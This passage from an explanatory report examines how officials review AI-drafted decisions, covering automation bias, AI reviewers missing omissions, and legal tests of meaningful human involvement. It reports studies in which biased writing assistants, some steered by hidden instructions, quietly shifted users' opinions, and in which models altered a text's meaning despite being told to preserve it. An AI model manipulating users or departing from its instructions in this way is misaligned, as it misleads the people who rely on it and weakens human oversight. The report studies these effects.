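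AI reviewers are particularly weak at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested systems that check a note about a medical consultation for mistakes against the transcript. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. The error was a deleted fact in 298 of the copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

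The first test measured how often a reviewer scored the flawed note lower than the sound one, where chance would give 50%. Eight versions of the reviewer did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. In practice, a reviewer has no sound copy to compare a note with. In a harder test without that copy, the best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking whether anything was missing, asking eight times or rewording the instructions made little difference.

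An omission leaves no sentence for the system to check, so Fox and colleagues had the reviewer list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. This caught far more omissions. One version found 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes, while another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed omissions when the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding that was also mentioned in the diagnosis.

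In an office where 10% of drafts have an omission, the second version would flag about nine of every 100 drafts, and four of those would have an omission. About six of the 91 drafts it passed would also have one, so a pass lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to 7%. If the official sees the pass and halves his checking time, the AI reviewer may do more harm than good.

Fox and colleagues mostly tested one family of models, with extended reasoning switched off to keep costs down. A model from a second family found 19–20.5% of omissions without the list of facts, and current systems with more time to reason may do better. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, which runs AI reviewers of this kind. The company might prefer to report that they work, so the poor results are easier to believe than the improvement.

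Unlike AI reviewers, people do not seem to find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's study caught both at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. The improved AI reviewer did at least as well on omissions, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A person and an AI reviewer may still be useful together if they miss different things. The AI system can check every date and dose against the file, which gives the official more time to look for what the draft leaves out.

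### Ways to improve review

The simplest improvement is to make errors quicker to find, for example by linking each statement in a draft to the page of the file that supports it. In Lijo's example, cutting κ from five minutes to two shortens the best check from 12.3 minutes to 6.8 and lowers escaped errors from 0.85% to 0.34%. A reviewer with only three minutes would let through 2.2% instead of 5.5%. Lijo presents this as an untested prediction.

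*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports experiments on a simpler task than reviewing drafts, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation made an answer easy to check, and when they could earn more money by being right. A benefits office can make drafts easy to check, but it would have to find its own way to make accuracy matter to an official who is behind on his letters.

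Such links help reviewers find omissions only if they also run from the case file to the draft. The system could list every document in the file and show where the draft deals with it, so that the doctor's letter appears with "not mentioned" beside it. This would adapt for people the list of facts that helped the AI reviewers. Ordinary software, not the model that wrote the draft, should build the list from the case file.

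Offices can counter reviewers' over-trust in AI drafts by planting test errors. Airport security systems insert fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught them. An office could plant an error in one draft in twenty and remove it before the letter goes out. An official who reviews 40 letters a day would see two such drafts daily. After a month, the office would have 40 results, enough to estimate the official's catch rate to within about 15 percentage points.

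Testing people with known errors measures how well they check, and some evidence suggests that it also changes how they check. In an experiment with only 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reported that people searching simulated baggage found more of the rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

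The planted errors must resemble the real ones. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors he made by replacing a figure with another company's, which made the same number appear twice in the brief, but only 44–67% of other kinds. An office that plants only misspelt names and impossible dates will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. It should also plant omissions, by deleting the passage about a decisive document from the draft.

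Protected time means that the office reserves a minimum period for each review and lowers the quota to fit. In a small direct test in radiology, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed, and major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. But extra time may not help a reviewer who trusts the draft. One who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error will stop after 50 seconds even if the office gives him twenty minutes. Protected time therefore probably works best with test errors, from which the reviewer learns how often he is wrong to stop early.

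Judge Wingate adopted a second reader as a safeguard after the errors in his restraining order. If two reviewers each catch a third of errors independently, together they catch 56%, but reviewers are rarely independent. Both may find the same invented sentence convincing, and the second may relax after seeing that the first approved the draft. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system or miss a problem it had not reported.

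Double reading has a better record in breast screening. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) pooled studies of mammograms and found that two readers, with a way to settle disagreements, detected modestly more cancers than one. Each reader looks at the mammogram itself, so a second benefits reviewer who reads only the draft is in a weaker position. The office would probably gain more by giving her the file without the draft, asking her to list the most important facts, and comparing her list with the letter. That takes longer, so it may suit a random sample of refusals better than all of them.

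### A trial on real case files

Agencies most need to know how many errors remain in real decisions when officials review AI drafts, compared with when they write the decisions themselves, but none of these studies measured this. A trial could do so with closed benefit files. Experts would agree on the facts and rules that each decision must address. The agency would then randomly assign files to officials who write their own decisions, officials who review AI drafts in the usual way, and officials who review them with some or all of the four improvements.

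The drafts should contain the system's own errors at their natural rate, plus some planted omissions and false statements so that rare kinds of error occur often enough to count. Auditors who do not know which group produced a decision would then compare it with the file. Lijo recommends auditing every group this way, because officials who work alone make mistakes too. The officials should also work under the trial's conditions for months, since their trust in the system may grow as they use it.

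The results would show how much time AI drafting saves and how many extra errors it lets through. If drafts save 18 minutes per decision but lead to three more escaped errors per hundred decisions, they save time overall only if each escaped error takes up less than 18/0.03, or 600, minutes of staff time. An agency can make its own estimate of that staff time, but it would have to count separately the months a claimant goes without money.

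Such a trial would need about 900 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in escaped errors from 5% to 2.5%. One official handling forty letters a day would get through 900 in less than five weeks. In practice the agency would need more decisions and would have to spread them over dozens of officials, because one person's decisions tend to share the same mistakes. The audits would take longer than the reviews, since an auditor has to read each file in full. If the agency later repeated the trial on live cases, it would also have to hold back every letter with a planted error until someone had corrected it.

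## Does the draft change what the signer decides?

A draft with no errors can still change the result. Suppose an official would have believed the warehouse worker's doctor if he had started from the file, but he reads a finished refusal first. Its facts are correct, it applies the right rule, and its argument for preferring the examiner's opinion is reasonable, so even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to correct. The official signs, and the claimant loses a benefit he would otherwise have granted her.

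### Three kinds of influence

Anchoring is the tendency to stay near the first answer one sees, even if that answer carries no information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave her about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave her about five.

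In automation bias, the official accepts the refusal because he thinks the system is usually right. The drafted reasons can also persuade him by their content, just as they would if a colleague had written them. An AI-drafted refusal combines an answer, a trusted source and an argument, so it can influence him in all three ways at once. Each influence needs a different remedy. Hiding the proposed outcome until he has noted his own would reduce anchoring, telling him how often the system is wrong would reduce automation bias, and showing him the best case for the other side would counter a one-sided argument.

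Two sets of experiments help separate these effects. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits to describe men and women. Biased AI advice made their choices more or less stereotyped, depending on the direction of the bias. Recommendations without any explanation had about as large an effect as short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, so people did not need an argument to be influenced. In one part of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people were influenced by a biased AI system that they believed was another person. As they worked with it to judge whether faces looked sad, their "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. These were quick judgments by people with nothing at stake, and an official weighing medical evidence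 may be harder to influence.

### Deciding before the draft or after it

Some judges try to avoid the problem by deciding first. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey of judges, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has settled on his judgment, in areas of law he knows particularly well. Two state judges, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, also told Wu that they decide before AI helps them draft. At the American Arbitration Association, the order is reversed, and the arbitrator reacts to an outcome that AI has proposed.

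If the official reached his conclusion before the draft existed, the draft cannot have caused it. If he read the draft first and agreed with it, he might have reached the same conclusion anyway, or the draft might have led him to it, and he may not know which. It is therefore much easier to support the claim that he made the decision if he reached his conclusion first. This matters most where the law requires his personal judgment.

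Rodriguez also uses AI to prepare, so his practice is not a pure example of deciding first. He has it produce a timeline of the case and the parties' claims, and he might ask it to suggest questions for a lawyer or find weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. For a hypothetical age discrimination case, he described uploading everything and asking for statements that appear discriminatory. A judge who asked only for those would see the evidence that favours the employee but not any innocent explanations elsewhere in the record. Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and that the tool is "just an extra set of eyes". Even so, AI may have influenced which passages he noticed before he decided.

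Deciding first also protects the outcome better than it protects the reasons. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes how Oxford researchers had language models turn people's texts on contested topics into improved social media posts. The models systematically changed the posts' positions, even when told to preserve the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found significant changes of meaning in essays even when models were asked only to correct the grammar.

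In the benefit case, the official might refuse the claim because he thinks the examiner's report is more recent. The draft could instead describe the claimant's doctor as unreliable, which might count against the claimant when she next applies.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence that AI text can change its user's mind comes from experiments on writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned each person to write alone or with one of two assistants. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, one with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good and the other that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, and the writer could accept it word by word, ask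 for another or ignore it.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without any of the assistant's words and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's view, so convenience explains part of the effect. But those who took four to six minutes also moved, by about half as much.

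The assistants also affected how people answered a survey after the task. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced.

A larger follow-up in March 2026 covered more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 participants, according to the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* In one, the assistant favoured standardised tests in education. In the other, it took sides on the death penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified crops and fracking. About a third of participants rejected the suggestions (30.8% and 35.3%),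 according to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026). The second experiment recorded people's opinions before and after they wrote, and confirmed that those opinions had moved towards the assistant's position.

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased AI suggestions changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. An official who rewrites a draft in his own words may therefore be influenced more than one who only reads it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that opinions shift because writers' thoughts become anchored around the suggestions and personalising the text puts the AI's framing into their own voice, though the evidence for this explanation is not strictly causal.

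Unlike these participants, officials have training, a file to consult and a duty to the claimant. The researchers also made their assistants biased on purpose, but an agency can do much the same without meaning to. For example, a standing instruction to prefer the medical examiner gives every official in the office a biased assistant. The drafts that officials sign are also much longer than the suggestions in these experiments, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence.

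### Judges and doctors with AI advice

Judges have so far been fairly resistant to risk scores, a simpler kind of AI advice than a draft decision. Many US courts use these scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how the scores affect decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and concludes that the effects have been modest at most. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a recommendation based on the score followed it 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongful release and wrongful detention did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation.

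Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so the 70% doesn't measure influence. Equal error rates don't rule out influence, because the recommendations could have improved some decisions and worsened as many others, changing who went to jail. But other studies also found that judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence fell over time, so judges there didn't become more dependent on them.

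Radiologists were much easier to mislead than judges. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. One possible reason is that a risk score covers only one of the questions in a bail decision, whereas the suggested rating, like a drafted refusal, covers the whole decision.

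Chen and colleagues (2024) tested written drafts rather than scores or ratings in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. Six cancer specialists answered simulated messages from patients. Their own replies had a median of 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the replies the doctors produced by editing those drafts. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' unaided replies. The doctors may have welcomed the extra explanation, but starting from a draft changed the advice they gave.

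People may also leave AI text alone because it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid researchers to edit abstracts for a mock conference. Researchers who did not know the source of their abstract changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. The difference largely disappeared when researchers knew the source. Reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often, so lighter editing did no obvious harm in this case.

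Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the order of work in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI. This supports Rodriguez's order as a way to keep a decision independent, but the radiologists resisted the AI's correct advice as well as its mistakes, perhaps because people defend an answer once they have committed to it. The study is small and concerns short findings, so it can't show how an official would respond to a two-page refusal that contradicts his note.

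### Scores and acceptances in peer review

Scientific peer review offers far more data, because some conferences publish their reviews and scores. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three leading machine learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a review as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%.

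AI-assisted reviews were more generous, mainly to weak papers. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. For papers that this review rated 3 or lower out of 10, the AI-assisted reviews averaged about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews. The gap disappeared for better papers. When they had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Reviewers who used AI still distinguished good papers from bad, though less sharply than those who did not. Abdulhai and colleagues found a larger gap at a recent AI conference, where AI-generated reviews averaged a full point higher.

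Senior researchers then write meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and give a decision. Sharma and colleagues modelled acceptance at one of the conferences, accounting for a paper's average score, the disagreement between reviewers and the subject area. AI assistance in the meta-review raised the log-odds of acceptance by 0.214. This multiplies the odds by 1.24, so a paper with an even chance of acceptance would have about a 55% chance. The reported 95% interval (0.204 to 0.224) is implausibly narrow, since about 19,000 papers could not give a margin smaller than roughly 0.06 either way. A corrected interval would probably still exclude zero.

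None of this shows that AI changed a score or a decision, because the reviewers chose whether to use it. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, which removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer short of time may both give a safe middling score and ask a chatbot to write the review. Word frequencies also can't show whether a reviewer chose the score before opening the chatbot, in which case the AI had no effect on it.

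For meta-reviews, the decision may affect whether senior researchers use AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that they might use it for acceptances, which mostly need a summary, and write rejections themselves because these need careful criticism. Lenient researchers may also use AI more. The team's test makes it unlikely that the researchers were copying AI recommendations. When GPT-4o was given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19.1% of them, whereas the conference had accepted 46.5%. If senior researchers had followed a model like that, AI-assisted meta-reviews would have been harsher than the rest.

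### When a changed outcome is better

A draft that changes the official's decision may also correct it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled for the creditor by default, as it can when the person sued does not respond. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the amount should have been lower. The team then built an AI assistant that cites the documents it relies on. The largest gains were on the legal requirements that involve the most searching through documents, where people using the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time than people without it. The assistant helps with checking rather than writing a finished judgment.

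Bail decisions show how inconsistent unaided judges can be. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mostly means failing to appear in court. But another study in their review found that some judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they noticed relevant details it lacked. A draft that made every judge follow the algorithm would help weaker judges but prevent better ones from improving on it.

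In bail cases, researchers can at least check whether a released defendant came back to court, but the warehouse worker's case has no such test. Suppose 60 of 100 officials would refuse her and 40 would grant the benefit. If all of them follow a drafted refusal, claimants like her get the same answer whoever handles the file, which is fairer in one respect. But 40 of every 100 lose a benefit they would have received, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the examiner was right. People who think the law entitles her to the official's own judgment would object even if the examiner was right.

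### A trial with opposite drafts

An agency could measure a draft's influence by giving officials opposite drafts for the same closed files. For each file, it would prepare a refusal and a grant, both accurate and equally well argued, and randomly choose which one an official sees. Other officials would decide without a draft. If 70% refuse after reading a refusal and 50% refuse after reading a grant, the draft determined about 20% of the decisions, assuming nobody reacts against it. If 65% refuse with no draft, the draft grants changed more decisions than the draft refusals did.

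Officials in another group would record an outcome before seeing either draft and could then change that outcome, which would test Rodriguez's order. To separate the three kinds of influence, the agency could show some officials only a recommended outcome and tell others that a colleague had written the draft. It would need about 390 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, and more if each official decides many files.

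Before the trial starts, independent experts should decide the same files without seeing any drafts. For files on which the experts agree, the agency can count how many of the changed decisions were corrections and how many were new mistakes. For the rest, it can measure only how much the drafts changed officials' decisions and whether the officials became more consistent.

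## How much human involvement makes a decision a human one in law?

An agency could run a trial with drafts recommending opposite outcomes, find that the result depended on the draft in a fifth of its cases, and still describe every refusal as a human decision because an official signed it. This description matters legally because many laws give people rights against automated decisions, such as having a person look at the case again, and some of these rights do not apply if a person was already involved. An organisation can therefore avoid some duties by having an official sign a machine's draft.

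The employment law firm Littler points out that Californian employers can avoid having the state's rules on automated decisions apply to their software if they make hiring decisions with enough human involvement. How much involvement counts as enough therefore matters a great deal.

*Morgan* and *Pintarich* came from general rules about official decisions. Legislators have since written tests for software, and six of them could bear on a decision like the benefit refusal:

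| Law | Test | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Whether the decision is "based solely on automated processing" | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Whether there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Whether a person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | 1 January 2026, with compliance on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
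| Colorado's 2026 statute | Whether the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| California's law on medical necessity | Whether a licensed clinician made the determination | 1 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can effectively oversee the system | 2 December 2027 for systems that assess benefit claims |

### When a score is the decision

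Article 22 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit. An organisation may leave such a decision entirely to software only if a contract makes this necessary, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The EU's data protection regulators advised early on that the article still applies when human involvement is only token.

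The EU Court of Justice interpreted the article in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person named only as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the lending decisions.

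The court saw a gap in this arrangement. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The lender, which would owe an explanation, usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

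An AI-drafted refusal is closer to a finished decision than a credit score is, because it already contains the outcome and the reasons. If officials sign nearly every draft, a claimant can argue that the draft was the decision. But the gap that worried the court arose because two companies shared the work. An agency that both runs the drafting system and signs the letter can answer for both, so a court might not extend the ruling to it. The court also didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

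### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act does not define meaningful involvement. The only factor it requires organisations to consider is how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as health or reliability. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, advises that review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

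The Act also relaxed the old prohibition. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. The warehouse worker's scan and medical reports are health data, so a British agency would need either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the automated decision. The 1998 social security legislation may well be such a law, since it allows computers to decide claims.

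The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who could have stopped a letter but never read it would pass this test but probably fail the one that applies to everybody else.

California's test is more specific about the reviewer, who must have knowledge and authority and must actually analyze the case. An early version of the rules covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a person's decision by serving as a key factor in it, which would have included many AI drafts. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records that the agency also deleted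 a requirement for businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess a system's risks.

California's rules would not help the warehouse worker in any case. They generally bind for-profit businesses, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*. The covered decisions listed by PYMNTS include lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not public benefits.

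### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's law depends less on what the reviewer does. *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law. The new law applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, for example by scoring or classifying a person or recommending an outcome. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, unlike California, does not exclude every decision that a person reviews. A company could still argue that a reviewer who examined each case independently had removed the software's influence.

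Colorado's statute does not cover clerical uses or tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. It does cover public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a state benefits agency is one. A private contractor that decides claims for the agency would more easily fall under the statute. Most hospitals and clinics are largely exempt.

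A person who receives an adverse outcome may request human review after the decision, and the organisation must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". These are the most demanding requirements for a reviewer in any of the six laws, but they apply only when someone requests a review.

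The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would require a reviewer who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker and can do the review without the software's help, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The wording could change, since the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the statute's start date.

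### Clinicians and overseers

California's Senate Bill 1120 bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary, though software may still approve care. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide that care is medically unnecessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

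Refusals made as quickly as Cigna's doctors are alleged to have made them could hardly meet this standard. Cigna's defence that its system was not AI would not help under this law, because it also covers ordinary algorithms.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs design. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

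These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for benefit systems as 2 December 2027.

### The benefit refusal under the tests

Suppose the four general laws all covered the warehouse worker's agency. The third arrangement, in which the AI proposes the outcome and an official signs, needs two rows because the official may study the file or only glance at the letter.

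| Arrangement | EU, after SCHUFA | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official does everything | Human | Human | Human | Not covered |
| Official decides, AI writes the reasons | Human | Human | Human | Probably not covered |
| AI proposes, official studies the file | Probably human, but doubtful if he follows nearly every draft | Human | Human | Probably covered |
| AI proposes, official signs after a minute | Probably automated | Probably automated | Automated | Covered |
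| AI issues the refusal | Automated | Automated | Automated | Covered |

The laws differ most in how they treat the careful official. In California, his analysis makes the decision human, so the claimant has no rights under the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the claimant probably has those rights, because the recommendation can influence even an official who reads every page. Given the evidence on anchoring, ZwillGen's argument for the company would be easier to believe if the official had recorded his own conclusion before he saw the draft.

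All four laws treat the second arrangement leniently. Their tests concern the outcome, and none requires the person who chose it to have worked out the reasons, even though working them out might have changed the decision. A summary can also change the outcome without recommending one, but a tool like the one behind Dr Adé's refusal might fall outside Colorado's statute because it only summarises.

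Article 14 divides the arrangements differently. An agency could satisfy it with a well-designed system and a trained official, even if that official signed the worker's letter after a minute, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they review each decision. It also doesn't forbid the fourth arrangement if somebody can monitor the system and intervene. A refusal could therefore comply with Article 14 but breach Article 22.

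If the dispute were about whether an insurer must pay for the worker's treatment, the medical-necessity law would prohibit even the first arrangement unless the official was a qualified clinician. It would prohibit the fourth however accurate the system was.

### What an outsider can check

An inspector can check some parts of these tests from documents. Training records show whether the official attended a course, and his job description shows whether he may change an outcome. Software logs show how long he had the letter open and whether he opened the doctor's report first. But the logs can't show whether he read the report, and an official with forty letters to finish may never have time to use his authority to change an outcome.

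Whether he "analyses" the output or "defaults" to it depends on his thinking, which the courts in the later *Morgan* litigation and in Chubut declined to investigate. Data protection law can avoid that inquiry because an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed automated fraud findings before it deactivated drivers' accounts. The court did not need to know what any employee had been thinking. It found too little evidence of a real assessment and described the staff's part as hardly more than symbolic.

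Colorado's test may be harder to apply to a single case, although it looks more objective, because deciding whether a recommendation affected the outcome requires knowing what the official would have done without it. An experiment that gives officials opposite drafts can estimate this for an office, and a dated note of the official's first view can help in one claimant's case. Without either, the attorney general would have to infer influence from how the office works.

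### Do few overrides prove a rubber stamp?

The override rate, the share of proposed outcomes that officials change, is the easiest evidence to collect. The lenders' habit of following the score counted against SCHUFA, and Sidley treats the absence of any recorded disagreement with ChatGPT in the NEH grants case as a warning sign.

The rate depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the official's care. If he changes only wrong outcomes,

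override rate = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts he catches

Suppose an official works with a system that proposes the wrong outcome in 2% of its drafts, and he catches every error. His colleague works with a system that is wrong 20% of the time, and she catches one error in ten. Both override 2% of drafts, but he lets no wrong outcomes through, while she lets through 18 in every 100 decisions.

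An inspector can learn more from a long run without overrides, but still not enough. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and an official catches a third of its errors, like the doctors in Biro's study, he will override one draft in 60 on average. The chance that he overrides none is about 51% on a day with forty letters, but about one in 700,000 over 800 letters, roughly a month's work. A month without an override therefore means that the drafts are much better than assumed or that the official is much less careful.

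To find out whether the official missed errors or there were none to correct, an auditor has to compare a sample of the drafts with the case files. If 5% of the sample is wrong, then about 40 of the 800 drafts were wrong and the official corrected none of them. In the NEH case, the lack of disagreement was persuasive mainly because there was so much in ChatGPT's explanations that a reader could disagree with.

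A high override rate does not prove good review either. If a regulator required at least 5% of drafts to be overridden, officials could meet the target by changing sound ones, and some claimants would be denied benefits that the system had correctly proposed to grant.

A careful official using an excellent system and a careless official using a poor one can both agree with the system in almost all cases. If "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA test depends only on how often they agree, the law treats both officials' decisions as automated. That result is defensible for the claimant, whose outcome depends on the system either way, but it gives an agency less reason to pay for careful review.

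### Whether oversight rules make poor systems respectable

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks the tests are based on a mistake. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they expect of people with research on how people perform. He concluded, first, that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and seldom improve the results reliably.

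His second conclusion, more troubling for legislators, is that if people cannot catch a system's errors, requiring them to try makes the system look safe without making it so. An agency can then adopt software that the public would reject if it ran alone. When the software fails, both the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer, which would in effect make Elish's moral crumple zone part of the law.

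AI drafting strengthens his argument where human involvement also removes rights. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts wrongly refuse a claim. In one office the system issues them all, and each claimant has a right to human intervention. If 40 of the 100 use it and a careful reviewer corrects 80% of their cases, 68 errors remain. In another office an official checks every draft and catches a third of the errors, so 67 remain. The results are almost the same, and the second office would do worse if its official were less careful. Yet its official has read all 1,000 letters, and its claimants have lost the right to intervention. A benefits claimant would normally keep an ordinary appeal, but a rejected job applicant might have no other remedy.

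Green would require an institution, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. California, by contrast, deleted the duty to evaluate the need for human involvement.

His evidence came mostly from risk scores and similar predictions, and it predates language models that could draft decisions. The later studies of drafted medical replies support his first conclusion, though the Seoul doctors who already knew their cases did much better. People's ability to oversee a system therefore depends partly on how an office arranges the work, and a rule can require a better arrangement.

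Defenders of oversight rules also reply that a weak duty can still be enforced. If the law had no rule on review, the drivers in Amsterdam could not have complained that theirs was symbolic. Breaches of Article 22 can also lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An organisation that has to prove its review is real has a reason to give reviewers enough time and to find out what they miss.

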